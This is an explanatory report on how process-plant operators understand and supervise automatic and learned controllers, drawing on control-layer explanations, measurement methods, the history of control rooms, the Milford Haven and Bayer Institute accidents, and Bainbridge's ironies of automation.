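# How plant operators keep understanding learned industrial controllers, and how to design their supervision

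## What does an operator need to understand about an automated plant?

A refinery or chemical plant runs largely under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and computers compare the readings with target values and move valves to reduce the difference. The people who once moved those valves now work in a control room as operators. An operator supervises the plant and can change or switch off its controllers. Operators watch screens for most of a shift and step in when something goes wrong. Most of the controllers follow rules that engineers wrote, but some plants now also run learned controllers, whose rules come from training on data or on a simulator. An operator needs some understanding of either kind to supervise it. What the operator needs to understand, and in how much detail, depends on how the plant's control system is organized.

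### The layers of control in one distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. The components that boil most easily rise as vapour and leave at the top, and the rest collects as liquid at the bottom. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, one such column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). Yokogawa, which sponsored the article, supplied the controller that took over the job.

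A simplified version of that column has two valves. One admits steam to heat the liquid at the bottom, and the other admits a hot stream left over from elsewhere in the plant. Steam costs money, while the leftover heat is nearly free. Opening either valve boils off more liquid and lowers the level, and closing either lets the level rise.

The lowest layer of control consists of the field devices, here a level sensor and the two valves. The level is a controlled variable (CV), which the controller is meant to keep at a set value or within limits. Each valve position is a manipulated variable (MV), which the controller can change directly.

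One layer up, a PID loop ties a single CV to a single MV. It takes the error *e*, in this case the measured level minus the desired level (the setpoint), and computes a valve position *u* from it:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

The three terms in the bracket are the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the constants *K*, *T*ᵢ and *T*_d, and *u*₀ is the valve's resting position. If the setpoint is 50% and the level is 54%, the loop opens the steam valve somewhat. If the level then stays at 54%, the accumulated term keeps growing and the valve keeps opening. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, recounts that controllers of the 1920s lacked the accumulated term and settled slightly off target, so someone had to correct the remaining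 error by hand. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' introduction *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) puts the number of PID loops in the world at about 5 billion.

The loops run on a distributed control system (DCS), the networked computers and screens that operators use to watch and adjust them. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) reports that a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, has about a thousand values to read and a few hundred to set. The DCS it describes carries out whatever anyone enters. When an operator typed 99 instead of 9, a valve that had been 5% open went to 99% in one step, and hundreds of pounds of extra material could flow through it before a correction took effect.

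A supervisory optimiser sits above the loops and handles several variables together. In the column, it might keep the level within a band while shifting the heating from steam to waste heat. Refineries mostly use model predictive control (MPC) for this, which plans many valve moves at once from an explicit model of the plant. Each layer computes the targets, or setpoints, for the layer below. Skogestad gives typical time scales of seconds for the PID layer, minutes for the supervisory layer and hours for economic optimisation. The upper layers often have no software. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* place the operator beside the software in both of these layers, and add that automatic real-time optimisation is rare and manual control still common. The same operator may therefore supervise an optimiser on one unit and do the optimiser's work manually on another.

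Alarms and interlocks are not part of this chain. An alarm alerts the operator when a value crosses a limit or changes too fast, and the operator decides how to respond. An interlock is an automatic protection, separate from normal control, that blocks an action or shuts equipment down. If the column's level fell so far that the heating surfaces might run dry, an interlock could close both heating valves, regardless of the loops' outputs or the operator's commands.

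| Layer | In the example column | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and valve | Level reading, two valve positions | Compare with other readings; send a colleague to look |
| PID loop | Holds the level with the steam valve | Change the setpoint; switch the loop to manual and set the valve |
| Supervisory optimiser | Trades steam against waste heat | Change its targets or limits; switch it off |
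| Alarm | Warns of a high or low level | Find the cause and respond |
| Interlock | Stops the heating at a very low level | Let it act, or shut the column down earlier by hand |

A learned controller can replace the optimiser or move the valves itself. Its core is a policy, a function that turns current measurements into an action. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For the column, the reward might rise when the level is near its target and waste heat replaces steam, and fall when the product goes off specification. Nobody programs the second valve to open by two points when the level is 54% on a hot afternoon; the policy learns such behaviour in training. The controller at Yokkaichi sets both valve positions directly. Fixed, rule-based limits written by engineers constrain its output, the existing alarms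 and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control.

### What it takes to supervise a controller

Supervisory control has two meanings. Control engineers use the term for the software layer just described. In research on human work, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise under automatic control. This report uses the second meaning from here on.

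In normal running, the operator mostly scans many readings to check whether each is within its tolerance. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, considers failure detection perhaps the central task, and defines a failure as a lasting change that the system cannot correct by itself. He also cites an older point that operators want to know the state of a system in order to predict what is about to happen. For example, a level of 54% matters little if it is returning to 50%.

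The operator needs to know about the controller as well as the plant. *Operator Interface Requirements* (Bullemer, Reising and Jones, 2009), a paper from an industry consortium on abnormal plant situations, states that operators need to know the values and trends of the process, what these mean for safety and business, which actions are available and what their consequences are, and what colleagues and the automation are doing that affects the process.

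Understanding the controller means knowing what it is doing now, why it is doing that, what it will do next, and when its actions will stop being correct. Pilots asked most of these questions about the first automated cockpits.

To know what the column's controller is doing now, the operator needs to know the two valve positions, whether the optimiser is on, which loops are in manual, and whether a rule-based limit is holding a valve short of the position that the policy computed. The reason for a move is harder to see. The controller may close a steam valve because a level is low or because there is a fresh supply of waste heat, and the operator should expect different things in the two cases. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls that during the first 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was doing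 things with the valves that they had not thought of. The vendor says the moves were sound, but the operators had no way to tell them from the start of a fault, and so could not predict what would come next.

Krebsbach and Musliner found a clear case of the fourth ability in a refinery. A PID loop in the catalytic cracker maintains the reaction temperature by opening a valve to add more hot catalyst when the temperature drops. This works as long as the air supply is constant. In the incident they studied, a blower malfunction cut the combustion air by half, and the temperature dropped. The loop was programmed to respond by adding catalyst, which would have upset the balance further and cooled the reaction even more. The official procedure was for operators to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint, so that the loop would have no error to correct. To devise this step, or even understand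 it, an operator must know the plant, the controller's rule and the rule's unstated assumption that the air supply is constant.

Similar problems can occur in the column. Suppose the unit that supplies the waste heat shuts down and its stream goes cold. The column boils less and the level rises. A controller that responds to a high level by opening the heat-recovery valve then lets in more of the cold stream, which provides no heat. An operator who knows only that this valve opens at high level will think the controller is behaving normally. For a PID loop, an engineer can at least list the assumptions, such as that the stream is hot. A learned controller's assumptions depend partly on the range of conditions covered in training, which nobody can determine by inspecting the policy.

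Psychologists call the knowledge behind these abilities a mental model. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define mental models as the mechanisms people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. A model can be good enough for one of these uses and fail at another. Krebsbach and Musliner describe an operator who closes a valve in two large steps a few minutes apart, although the procedure calls for closing it gradually over half an hour. He knows where the valve should end up but misjudges how the plant will respond while it closes. The shortcut upsets the process, and when it is stable again hours later, he may not connect the upset with what he did.

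Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge, at a given moment, of the plant's state, what that state means and where the plant is heading. An operator who brings a good mental model to the shift can still lack situation awareness, for example by missing a level reading of 54% at 3 a.m.

### How researchers measure understanding

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly. Rouse and Morris review four studies that inferred people's models from their predictions or control actions, and in all four the inferred model differed systematically from the real system. They also warn that a model that reproduces someone's performance may not be the one that person uses.

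Asking people how well they understand a controller is easy but shows little about whether they do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that self-rated confidence or understanding measures users' opinions, not the practical effectiveness of an explanation. In Yokogawa's interview, the Yokkaichi staff put the reliability of their controller at 100%. A team might give that rating whether it could predict every valve move or none.

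Frozen-screen questions test situation awareness. The researcher stops a simulator without warning, blanks the displays and asks what the level is, whether it is rising and whether it will reach the alarm limit within five minutes. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's log. However, the test measures memory, and an operator with a good display doesn't need to memorise what they can see at a glance. It also interrupts the work and covers only the moments of the freeze. Studies that compared the scores with performance have found anything from strong correlations to none. Unless the researcher adds questions about the controller, an operator can answer every question about the plant correctly without knowing whether the optimiser is on.

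A more direct test of the controller's predictability is to show people a situation and ask what the controller will do. *RACCER* (2023), which proposes a way of explaining reinforcement learning through counterfactuals (situations in which the trained agent would have acted differently), used such a test with a game. Participants studied ten game states, each with the agent's action and some counterfactuals, and then predicted its action in ten states without explanations. Those who had seen *RACCER*'s counterfactuals were right 76.19% of the time. The significance of such a score depends on how often the agent takes its most common action. If a policy leaves the steam valve alone nine times out of ten, someone who always answers "no change" scores 90% but misses all the important moves. People can also predict an action correctly without knowing whether it is a good one. An operator who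 expects the heat-recovery valve to open at high level would still predict correctly when the waste heat has gone cold and opening the valve is the wrong action.

Fault diagnosis is closer to the operator's job. The researcher introduces a fault in a simulator and times how long the operator takes to name the cause. A fast wrong answer has to count as a failure, and the result holds only for the faults tested. Decision aids make recovery times harder to interpret. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a 2024 paper on a simulated formaldehyde plant, compares a group that works through on-screen procedures with a group that also has a suggestion box. The box gives the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm, and the exact value to enter. With this help, a quick recovery may show only that the operator can copy a number. To measure understanding,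 the researcher would have to remove the box or make its suggestions wrong.

The remaining measure is whether reliance matches the controller's real quality. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call it misuse when people rely on automation inappropriately and disuse when they reject its capabilities. Simple scores such as agreement and accuracy hide both. If a controller is right in 95 cases out of 100, an operator who accepts everything agrees with it 100% of the time and is right 95% of the time, but catches none of the five errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that the most common measure was final accuracy, which cannot show whether people distinguished good advice from bad. Newer measures record a person's decision before and after the advice, along with the advice itself. They count how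 often people abandon a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss when a person relies on an AI. Let *R* be the best expected score anyone could reach by relying on the AI in exactly the right cases, *R*ᵐ the best score possible at the person's actual rate of reliance, and *B* the score the person got. Up to a common scaling, *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from relying too much or too little overall, and *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from relying in the wrong cases. Suppose the column's controller does worse than manual control on ten shifts in a hundred. One operator switches it off on those ten shifts, and another switches it off on ten others. Both rely on it at the correct rate, so the second operator's whole loss comes from lacking the fourth ability,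 telling the cases apart.

These measures fit a control room imperfectly. When a controller moves the valves itself, there is no prior human decision to compare with. Once an operator has switched it off, only a simulator can show what it would have done. Reliance is also a matter of degree, as Lee and See point out, because an operator may leave the controller on but tighten its limits or watch it more closely. The people in the experiments are also seldom operators. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers. Moray quotes the engineer Jens Rasmussen on how greatly such laboratory tasks differ from plant work, where goals are often vague, mistakes can be enormously expensive, and highly trained people largely choose how to do the job.

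## What did earlier changes of control technology do to operators' understanding?

Learned controllers are the latest of several technologies to take over work from plant operators. Each earlier one also changed what operators could see of the plant, and so what they could learn about it. The evidence for this comes mostly from engineers' recollections, interviews with operators and accident investigations, and rarely from tests of what operators knew.

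### From hand valves to the central panel

In a plant without automatic control, a worker stands beside a distillation column and controls its level by hand. The worker reads a gauge, turns the steam valve and reads the gauge again. Being there, the worker hears the steam pass through the valve, notices a leak or a shaking pipe, and learns how long the column takes to respond. But the gauge shows only the present value, and a worker standing at one column knows little about the unit that feeds it.

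The chart recorder, which William Henry Bristol patented in 1888, used a pen to draw each reading on moving paper. Pitt's *Taking a Look Back at Control* explains that this record let operators see how the plant had responded to earlier adjustments. By 1920 Bristol's company could send readings electrically over several miles. It also sold electric valves, which someone watching the chart usually operated from a distance. Operators could now compare variables from different parts of a plant without walking between them, but they could no longer hear or feel the equipment, and they depended on the instruments being accurate.

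Pneumatic controllers, which work by air pressure, became standard in the oil, gas and chemical industries during the 1940s and took over routine corrections. Operators depended on instruments, but the first signals ran from 0 to 10 pounds per square inch, so an empty tank and a broken transmitter could look the same. Designers later made failures easier to recognize by adopting a standard range of 3 to 15 pounds per square inch, in which any pressure below 3 meant a failure.

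Air lines ran from hundreds of instruments to a central control room, where large panels held single-loop controllers, indicators, recorders and alarm lamps. Operators could monitor a whole unit from one spot, but they could no longer run it without the controllers. Pitt describes a refinery that an American company designed in 1951 for a country in Asia. Government officials asked the designers to remove most of the automatic controls so that thousands of people could have jobs reading gauges and turning valves. The officials were willing to accept lower performance and quality. The designers studied the request and replied that it was impossible.

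### The first process computers

On 12 March 1959 the RW-300 computer went fully online at the Texas Company's refinery in Port Arthur. It ran a unit that turned propylene into gasoline, and it raised the conversion from 80% to 91%. Once an hour it recalculated 19 parameters from measurements of the product's composition. It cost $98,000 and paid for itself in less than three years.

The first process computers did what control engineers call supervisory control. They changed the setpoints of ordinary controllers, which still operated the valves, so the plant kept running if the computer stopped. Operators therefore kept their panel and could still watch each loop follow its setpoint, but the reason for a new setpoint was harder to follow. An operator can work out from the panel why a colleague changed one setpoint in response to one low temperature, but not why a calculation changed 19 values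 together. Refineries met the same difficulty again with MPC.

In 1962 the British company ICI installed a Ferranti Argus 200 computer at its soda ash plant in Fleetwood, Lancashire, where it read 209 inputs and operated 90 control valves. In this arrangement, called direct digital control, the computer replaces the individual controllers. Operators lose the separate controllers that would keep each loop running if the computer failed, and the dials that gave them a second way to see what each loop was doing. According to Pitt, the process industries hesitated to adopt direct digital control for whole plants, partly because they feared that the main computer would fail.

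### From the panel to the screen

The DCS reduced that risk by spreading control over many small processors. Yokogawa introduced the first one in 1975, and Honeywell and Bristol followed that year. Konishi, a Yokogawa executive who worked on the company's system from 1981, writes in *CENTUM-History* that the aim for the operators' side was to reproduce the instrument panel on a screen with a keyboard. The controllers on the screen behaved like the ones on the panel, but the layout around them was not preserved.

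In *HMIs evolve in process control* (2006), Ian Nimmo, a control-room designer who had installed some of the early systems, describes what operators lost with the old panels. He writes that the panels were based on an analysis of the operator's tasks. Everything needed to run a boiler was in one place, with fuel gas next to feed water and the ignition system, its alarms and its interlocks within reach. Each controller had its trend beside it, so the operator could see which way every variable was moving without having to call it up. A drawing of the whole process often ran above the instruments.

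An early DCS screen showed a group of eight controllers at a time. Engineers copied the groups from the panel without a new task analysis, and where a task needed more than eight controllers, they split it over several pages. If keeping the butadiene column steady takes ten loops, for example, the operator sees eight and has to remember the other two. The only overview was a summary of the groups. The trends moved to a separate detail page, which operators opened only when they already suspected a problem, so in normal running they no longer noticed a slow drift in passing.

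The panels had faults of their own. In *Operator consoles*, Nimmo (2005) recalls that technicians mounted new instruments wherever they found a gap and left dead ones in place, until the logic of the original layout was lost. The overview drawings were often out of date, and some panels were so long that operators travelled along them on wheeled chairs. With a DCS, operators could reach every loop from one seat, and they adapted quickly by memorising which controller was on which page. Nimmo says they worked very well this way in normal conditions but had difficulty in abnormal ones, when they had to follow a disturbance across pages they could not see together.

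Operators who saw only part of the plant asked for more screens and more alarms so that they would know when something happened in the rest of it. Each alarm on a panel had needed its own lamp, wiring and space, so engineers had to choose which ones to install, but in a DCS they could add an alarm by filling in a box. The next generation of systems allowed several alarms on every measurement. In Nimmo's example, the number of alarms rose from 75 hardwired ones to 24,000. Many were duplicates, since a single event could trigger a level alarm, a rate-of-change alarm and then a bad-signal alarm when the transmitter went out of range.

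Having many configured alarms does little harm in normal operation, but during a disturbance it can cause an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Nimmo describes operators whose first task in a disturbance was to silence the alarms so that they could start dealing with the plant. They acknowledged the few most important alarms along with the rest and lost track of them.

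Control engineers next drew pictures of the process by copying the plant's piping diagrams onto a few hundred screens. Operators complained that these did not match how they thought about the plant, and they could still see only a small part of it at a time, which Nimmo calls seeing it through a keyhole. The engineers then gave the job to the operators, who made the pictures more accurate but kept the design. The screens used bright colours on black backgrounds for pumps, pipes and text as well as for alarms, so a new alarm was hard to pick out. Operators turned off the room lights to reduce the glare.

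Nimmo redesigns control rooms for a living, and the account is based on experience with many sites rather than a comparison of operators before and after the change. Accident investigators with no financial interest in redesigns later found several of the same defects.

### Pulp mills: from touch to symbols

Nimmo's operators already worked at a panel, but in some pulp mills of the 1980s, workers moved to the screen from the factory floor. They had judged the pulp by touching and smelling it, and now they judged it by numbers. The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff interviewed them for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), a study of three paper mills, a drug company and several office employers.

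The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a review from the year of publication, reports that the new work was cleaner and safer, but that skills that had taken years to acquire suddenly seemed useless. One worker compared the change to driving at night "with your lights out" while someone else pressed the accelerator. Some operators depended on a machine they did not trust. Others relied on it so fully that they failed to recognise a problem on the floor unless it also appeared on the screen. Some workers did come to understand better what they and their companies were doing, and one spoke of needing to see patterns in relation to the whole.

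Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, worked with several independent coders to extract from Zuboff's book the theory she built on these observations. In this theory, information technology can automate work that people did before, and it can also "informate", Zuboff's word for recording the work as data from which people can learn. To benefit from the data, workers need what Zuboff calls intellective skill, which consists of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. An operator who judges pulp by touch does none of this consciously, but one who works from data has to accept that a figure stands for the condition of the pulp, reason from several figures to a cause, and know the steps for getting those figures from the system.

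On this theory, how screens affect workers' understanding depends on whether managers train them and let them act on what they learn. Zuboff saw a self-reinforcing cycle in which managers restrict workers' discretion, workers withdraw because they have none, and their withdrawal seems to justify the restriction.

Zuboff's interviews are good evidence that operators lost a familiar way of knowing the process and felt the loss. They are weaker evidence for her theory, because she was studying how it felt to work with a computer, and a worker's report of understanding the mill better doesn't show that the worker could diagnose faults. Burton-Jones found that later information systems researchers had used the theory only piecemeal, although the book was famous.

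One response is to let operators help design the new system, since they know which information they use. *Computerization of the Control Function in a Process Industry* (Weikert, Persson and colleagues, 1993) studied a Swedish pulp producer that did so. The researchers interviewed 28 operators and ten other employees about the new control room, the workload and the working environment, and checked the screens against design guidelines. They assumed from the start that computerisation changes operators' mental picture of the process. Their case study can record how people experienced the change, but it has no comparison mill where operators took no part in the design. Nimmo's account of operator-drawn graphics is a reason for caution, because those operators made the pictures more accurate but did not restore the overview. At Bayer CropScience, operators asked for the displays they needed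 but did not get them in time.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. That morning, staff shut down every unit of the associated Pembroke Cracking Company except the catalytic cracker. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes what followed.

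A control valve at the outlet of one vessel in the cracking unit was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid hydrocarbon into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where refineries burn off unwanted gas. A drum ahead of the flare catches liquid, but it was not designed to hold this much. Liquid broke through and the drum's outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, reached an ignition source 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began. The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn. They went out on the Tuesday evening.

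An operator who trusts the valve indicator has no reason to suspect that valve. The fault could still have shown up in the flows. For a unit with one feed *F* and five product streams *P*₁ to *P*₅, the mass *M* held in the unit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = F - (P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4 + P_5)$$

If 100 tonnes an hour went in and the five products added up to 85, the unit would be filling at 15 tonnes an hour, whatever the indicator showed. The cracker's operators could easily read the feed rate. But Nimmo, drawing on HSE's investigation, reports that the five product flows could be spread over several displays, and that no display gave an overview of the unit on a suitable time scale. Nobody in the operations department had a complete picture of the unit. An operator would have had to collect all six flows, compare the feed with the total of the products, and repeat this often enough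 to tell a lasting imbalance from an ordinary swing.

The alarms showed where liquid was building up, but not why. They also came too fast. In its full 1997 report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. A single operator spending five seconds on each would have got through fewer than half of them, with no time left to add up flows.

HSE attributes the explosion to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems, not to the screens alone. The company had maintained its plant and instruments poorly and had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. It also tried to keep the cracker running when it should have shut it down. Better displays might have exposed the fault during the hours when the staff could still have stopped the feed, though they would not have opened the valve or enlarged the flare drum.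 The decision to keep running is also hard to separate from the inadequate displays, because the people who made it did not know that the unit was filling up.

### Institute, West Virginia, 2008

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience plant in the town of Institute that made methomyl, an ingredient for the insecticide Larvin. The explosion happened during the first start-up with a new control system. Two operators died, and the authorities told more than 40,000 people to stay indoors. The most complete account is *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the final report of the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

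The vessel, called the residue treater, destroyed leftover methomyl in waste solvent so that the plant could burn the waste as boiler fuel. The procedure was to fill the treater to about 30% with clean solvent, circulate it, heat it to 135 °C and only then feed in the waste. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. In hot solvent it breaks down as fast as it arrives, so its concentration stays below about 0.5%. If the vessel is cold, the methomyl accumulates and can all react at once when the temperature rises. Interlocks therefore kept the feed valve shut until temperature, pressure and circulation were right.

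That summer Bayer had replaced a Honeywell control system with a Siemens DCS. The old screens were essentially a spreadsheet, in which operators changed several values at a time from the keyboard. The new ones showed pictures of the equipment, and operators selected one device at a time with a mouse, which was clearer but slower. Operating some equipment required at least three of the five process screens. Operators asked for overview screens showing several pieces of equipment together, but these were not ready for the start-up. Some units also changed. For example, a vessel level once shown as "percent full" now appeared as a total quantity. Operators taped conversion sheets to the console, but some sheets had not yet been made on the day of the accident. One operator told investigators that the new system also gave the solvent ratio as a different number, and that at first "we were pretty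 much guessing".

The same operators had already learned the Siemens system on the neighbouring Larvin unit through four formal training sessions and a simulator. Managers concluded that this experience would carry over, although methomyl was much harder to control. They also assumed that operators who had helped design the displays knew the system well enough. For methomyl, operators trained themselves during their shifts as time allowed. Their written procedure was an unapproved draft that lacked the new system's operating details.

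The start-up went wrong well before anyone used the treater. A missing valve on one line and a broken valve on another upset the solvent balance, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of crystallizing. The crew came up with plausible explanations for what they saw.

| What the crew saw | What they concluded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| No crystals in the centrifuge | The reactor had made no methomyl | Methomyl was there, still dissolved |
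| Repeated high-level alarms in the centrifuges | The same fault that made the centrifuges trip | Dissolved methomyl was raising the liquid level |
| Temperature rising in the treater | The heater was working | Methomyl and a related chemical were breaking down; the heater's steam valve was shut |
| Pressure climbing in the treater | Deposits had blocked the vent pipe | A runaway reaction was producing gas |

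Laboratory samples contained up to 4% methomyl, above the 0.5% limit. Reviewing the results would have corrected the first error, but the staff did not do so. Meanwhile the plant was using up fresh solvent quickly, and the crew wanted the recovery system running.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, the control-room operator opened the feed valve by hand and let waste into the nearly empty, unheated treater. The crew had skipped the run with clean solvent. The temperature interlock should have blocked the feed, but operators had bypassed it. Programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. At the 6 a.m. shift change nobody mentioned that the treater was filling, so the day crew did not sample it.

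The evening crew started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m. The liquid was at 60 to 65 °C, and from 6:38 it warmed steadily. The operator took this for a normal heating cycle. At 10:21 circulation stopped, and within three minutes the temperature had reached 141 °C and was climbing by more than two degrees a minute. The pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25. Vent blockages had caused high pressure before, so the control-room operator asked two colleagues to check the vent. The operator also set the cooling to maximum. The treater exploded at 10:33, as the two colleagues approached it. Investigators estimated that it had contained at least 40% methomyl.

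Some operators had bypassed the interlock for years, starting before the new screens were installed. The treater's heater could reach only about 130 °C, five degrees short of the target, so they let heat from the first methomyl supply the last few degrees. This worked when the vessel was full of hot, clean solvent. Bresland and Vorderbrueggen (2009), the Board's chairman and its lead investigator, told the press that the workaround had become the norm and that the company had known about the weak heater for years. Bypassing the interlock required a password that control-room operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could get past troublesome safeguards.

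These operators' mental model predicted the treater's behaviour well under one condition, which nobody had stated. Similarly, the catalytic cracker's temperature loop worked only with a constant air supply.

The Chemical Safety Board lists five causes of the accident. Operators were inadequately trained on the new DCS, and two causes concern equipment and controls that nobody had properly tested before the start-up. The other two are that the treater was fed before it was filled and heated, and that excess methomyl turned the reaction into a runaway. The screen layout is not on the list, though the investigators describe how moving between screens slowed operators and reduced their awareness. They also judged that a proper handover between shifts would most likely have prevented the accident. Many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week, but the investigators could not determine whether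 fatigue played a part. Bayer had also removed the first-line supervisors from each unit, and the unit's one technical adviser worked the day shift.

An overview screen would probably have helped with the solvent balance upstream, but it is less clear that it would have helped at the treater. The plant had no instrument or sampling point for the most important variable, the methomyl concentration in the feed. The recorded data also showed steam flowing to the heater, although the steam valve was shut. An operator with a perfect overview would have seen steam flowing and the temperature rising, as in a normal start-up. To doubt that the start-up was normal, the operator needed to know that the treater contained no clean solvent, and that knowledge had been lost between shifts.

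### What later remedies restored

After Milford Haven, HSE recommended that display systems give an overview of the process, including mass and volume balances where appropriate. A decade later, Nimmo advocated designs in which a large overview shows everything one operator is responsible for, and more detailed displays cover the unit, then its parts, then single controllers. Selecting a point on one screen brings up the related trends and alarms on the others. Trends return to the main displays, so that operators can see a problem develop without waiting for an alarm. Pipes and vessels are grey, and strong colour is used only for abnormal conditions. A human-factors engineer leads the design together with an operator and a control engineer, and they start by analysing the tasks, as the designers of the old panels did.

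Such displays restore the two things operators lost in the move from the panel, the overview and the constant sight of trends. They can also calculate a mass balance and show it continuously, which the panel could not. They do not restore the direct contact with the material that Zuboff's pulp workers missed, and they are only as reliable as the instruments that supply their data.

The remedy for excess alarms was to be selective again, as limited panel space had once forced engineers to be. Engineers state each alarm's purpose and the response they expect from the operator, and they delete duplicates. Logic then suppresses alarms that are irrelevant to the current situation, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off. Nimmo reports reductions of about 70%. At the plant with 24,000 alarms, that would leave 7,200, still almost a hundred times as many as the 75 on the old panel.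 The suppression logic may therefore matter more in a disturbance than the deletions. Nimmo's figure also does not measure whether operators diagnose faults better with fewer alarms. Industry bodies have since turned both remedies into guidelines and standards.

Bayer did not rebuild the methomyl unit. The Chemical Safety Board asked for an independent study of the remaining control rooms, covering the screens, operator fatigue, and familiarity and training with the control systems. The company commissioned one and reported that it had made all the improvements, and the Board closed the matter in April 2013, according to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The Board also recommended that the company's hazard analyses specifically examine the risk of people deliberately bypassing safeguards (*Status Change Summary*, 2017). The team that analysed the methomyl unit in 2005 had assumed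 that the treater's temperature interlock would always be active, when some of the unit's operators were switching it off at every start-up.

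## Why does watching a controller erode understanding of it?

The operators at Milford Haven and Institute lacked an overview, training or both. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process operators, argued that even operators with good screens and training gradually lose the understanding they need to supervise a controller, because people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and the controller now does that work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) draws on other people's studies of operators and pilots. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument, and they still disagree about how well the results apply to professional operators.

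### Bainbridge's argument

Automation leaves the operator with the jobs of monitoring the controller and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge discusses taking over first because its difficulties also affect monitoring.

Operators who only watch a controller lose their sense of timing first. Suppose the level in the butadiene column is 54% and the operator wants 50%. A practised operator knows how far to open the steam valve and when to start closing it again. Someone out of practice opens the valve too far, sees the level drop to 46%, then closes it too far and sends the level back up. Bainbridge cites several studies that found this difference between experienced and inexperienced process operators. An expert who has only monitored for years may therefore control the plant like a beginner. The swings also make diagnosis harder, because the operator cannot tell whether a fault or the last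 valve move caused them. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than ordinary control requires.

Strauch (2017), an accident investigator, describes a cruise ship accident that followed this pattern closely in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the automatic steering, then widened its steering limit to silence alarms. The second mate took over the watch without knowing this. When the ship began to turn too sharply, he switched to manual steering, and his corrections made the swings grow until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. The accident happened partly because he timed his corrections poorly and partly because he did not know the settings that had started the turns.

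Knowledge of the plant fades as well. According to Bainbridge, people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked. Someone taught the same facts in a classroom soon forgets them, having no experience to relate them to. The Yokkaichi operators used to adjust a valve every 15 minutes, so they saw the results of about 32 adjustments in an eight-hour shift. Operators who did this for years can draw on that experience when they watch the learned controller, but newcomers cannot. Bainbridge worried about the same problem in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants with skills that later generations would not have.

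An operator in control also keeps a running picture of the plant in mind, which Bainbridge calls working storage. It consists mainly of conclusions and plans, such as "the level is high but will come down once the feed drops, so leave the steam alone". This picture takes time to build, so operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a controller immediately doesn't have that time, and must act on whatever the screen shows at that moment.

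Monitoring depends on sustained attention, or vigilance. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the watch went on. Bainbridge draws on this work to conclude that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to catch rare faults, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

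Control room operators usually have more to do than Mackworth's subjects, who watched a dial. They talk to colleagues, change setpoints and deal with minor alarms, so the half-hour limit does not apply to the whole shift. It applies best to the parts of the plant that give no trouble, including those run by a reliable controller. Bainbridge adds that manual operators are not vigilant about everything either. They notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be no better at noticing it in other variables than operators who only monitor.

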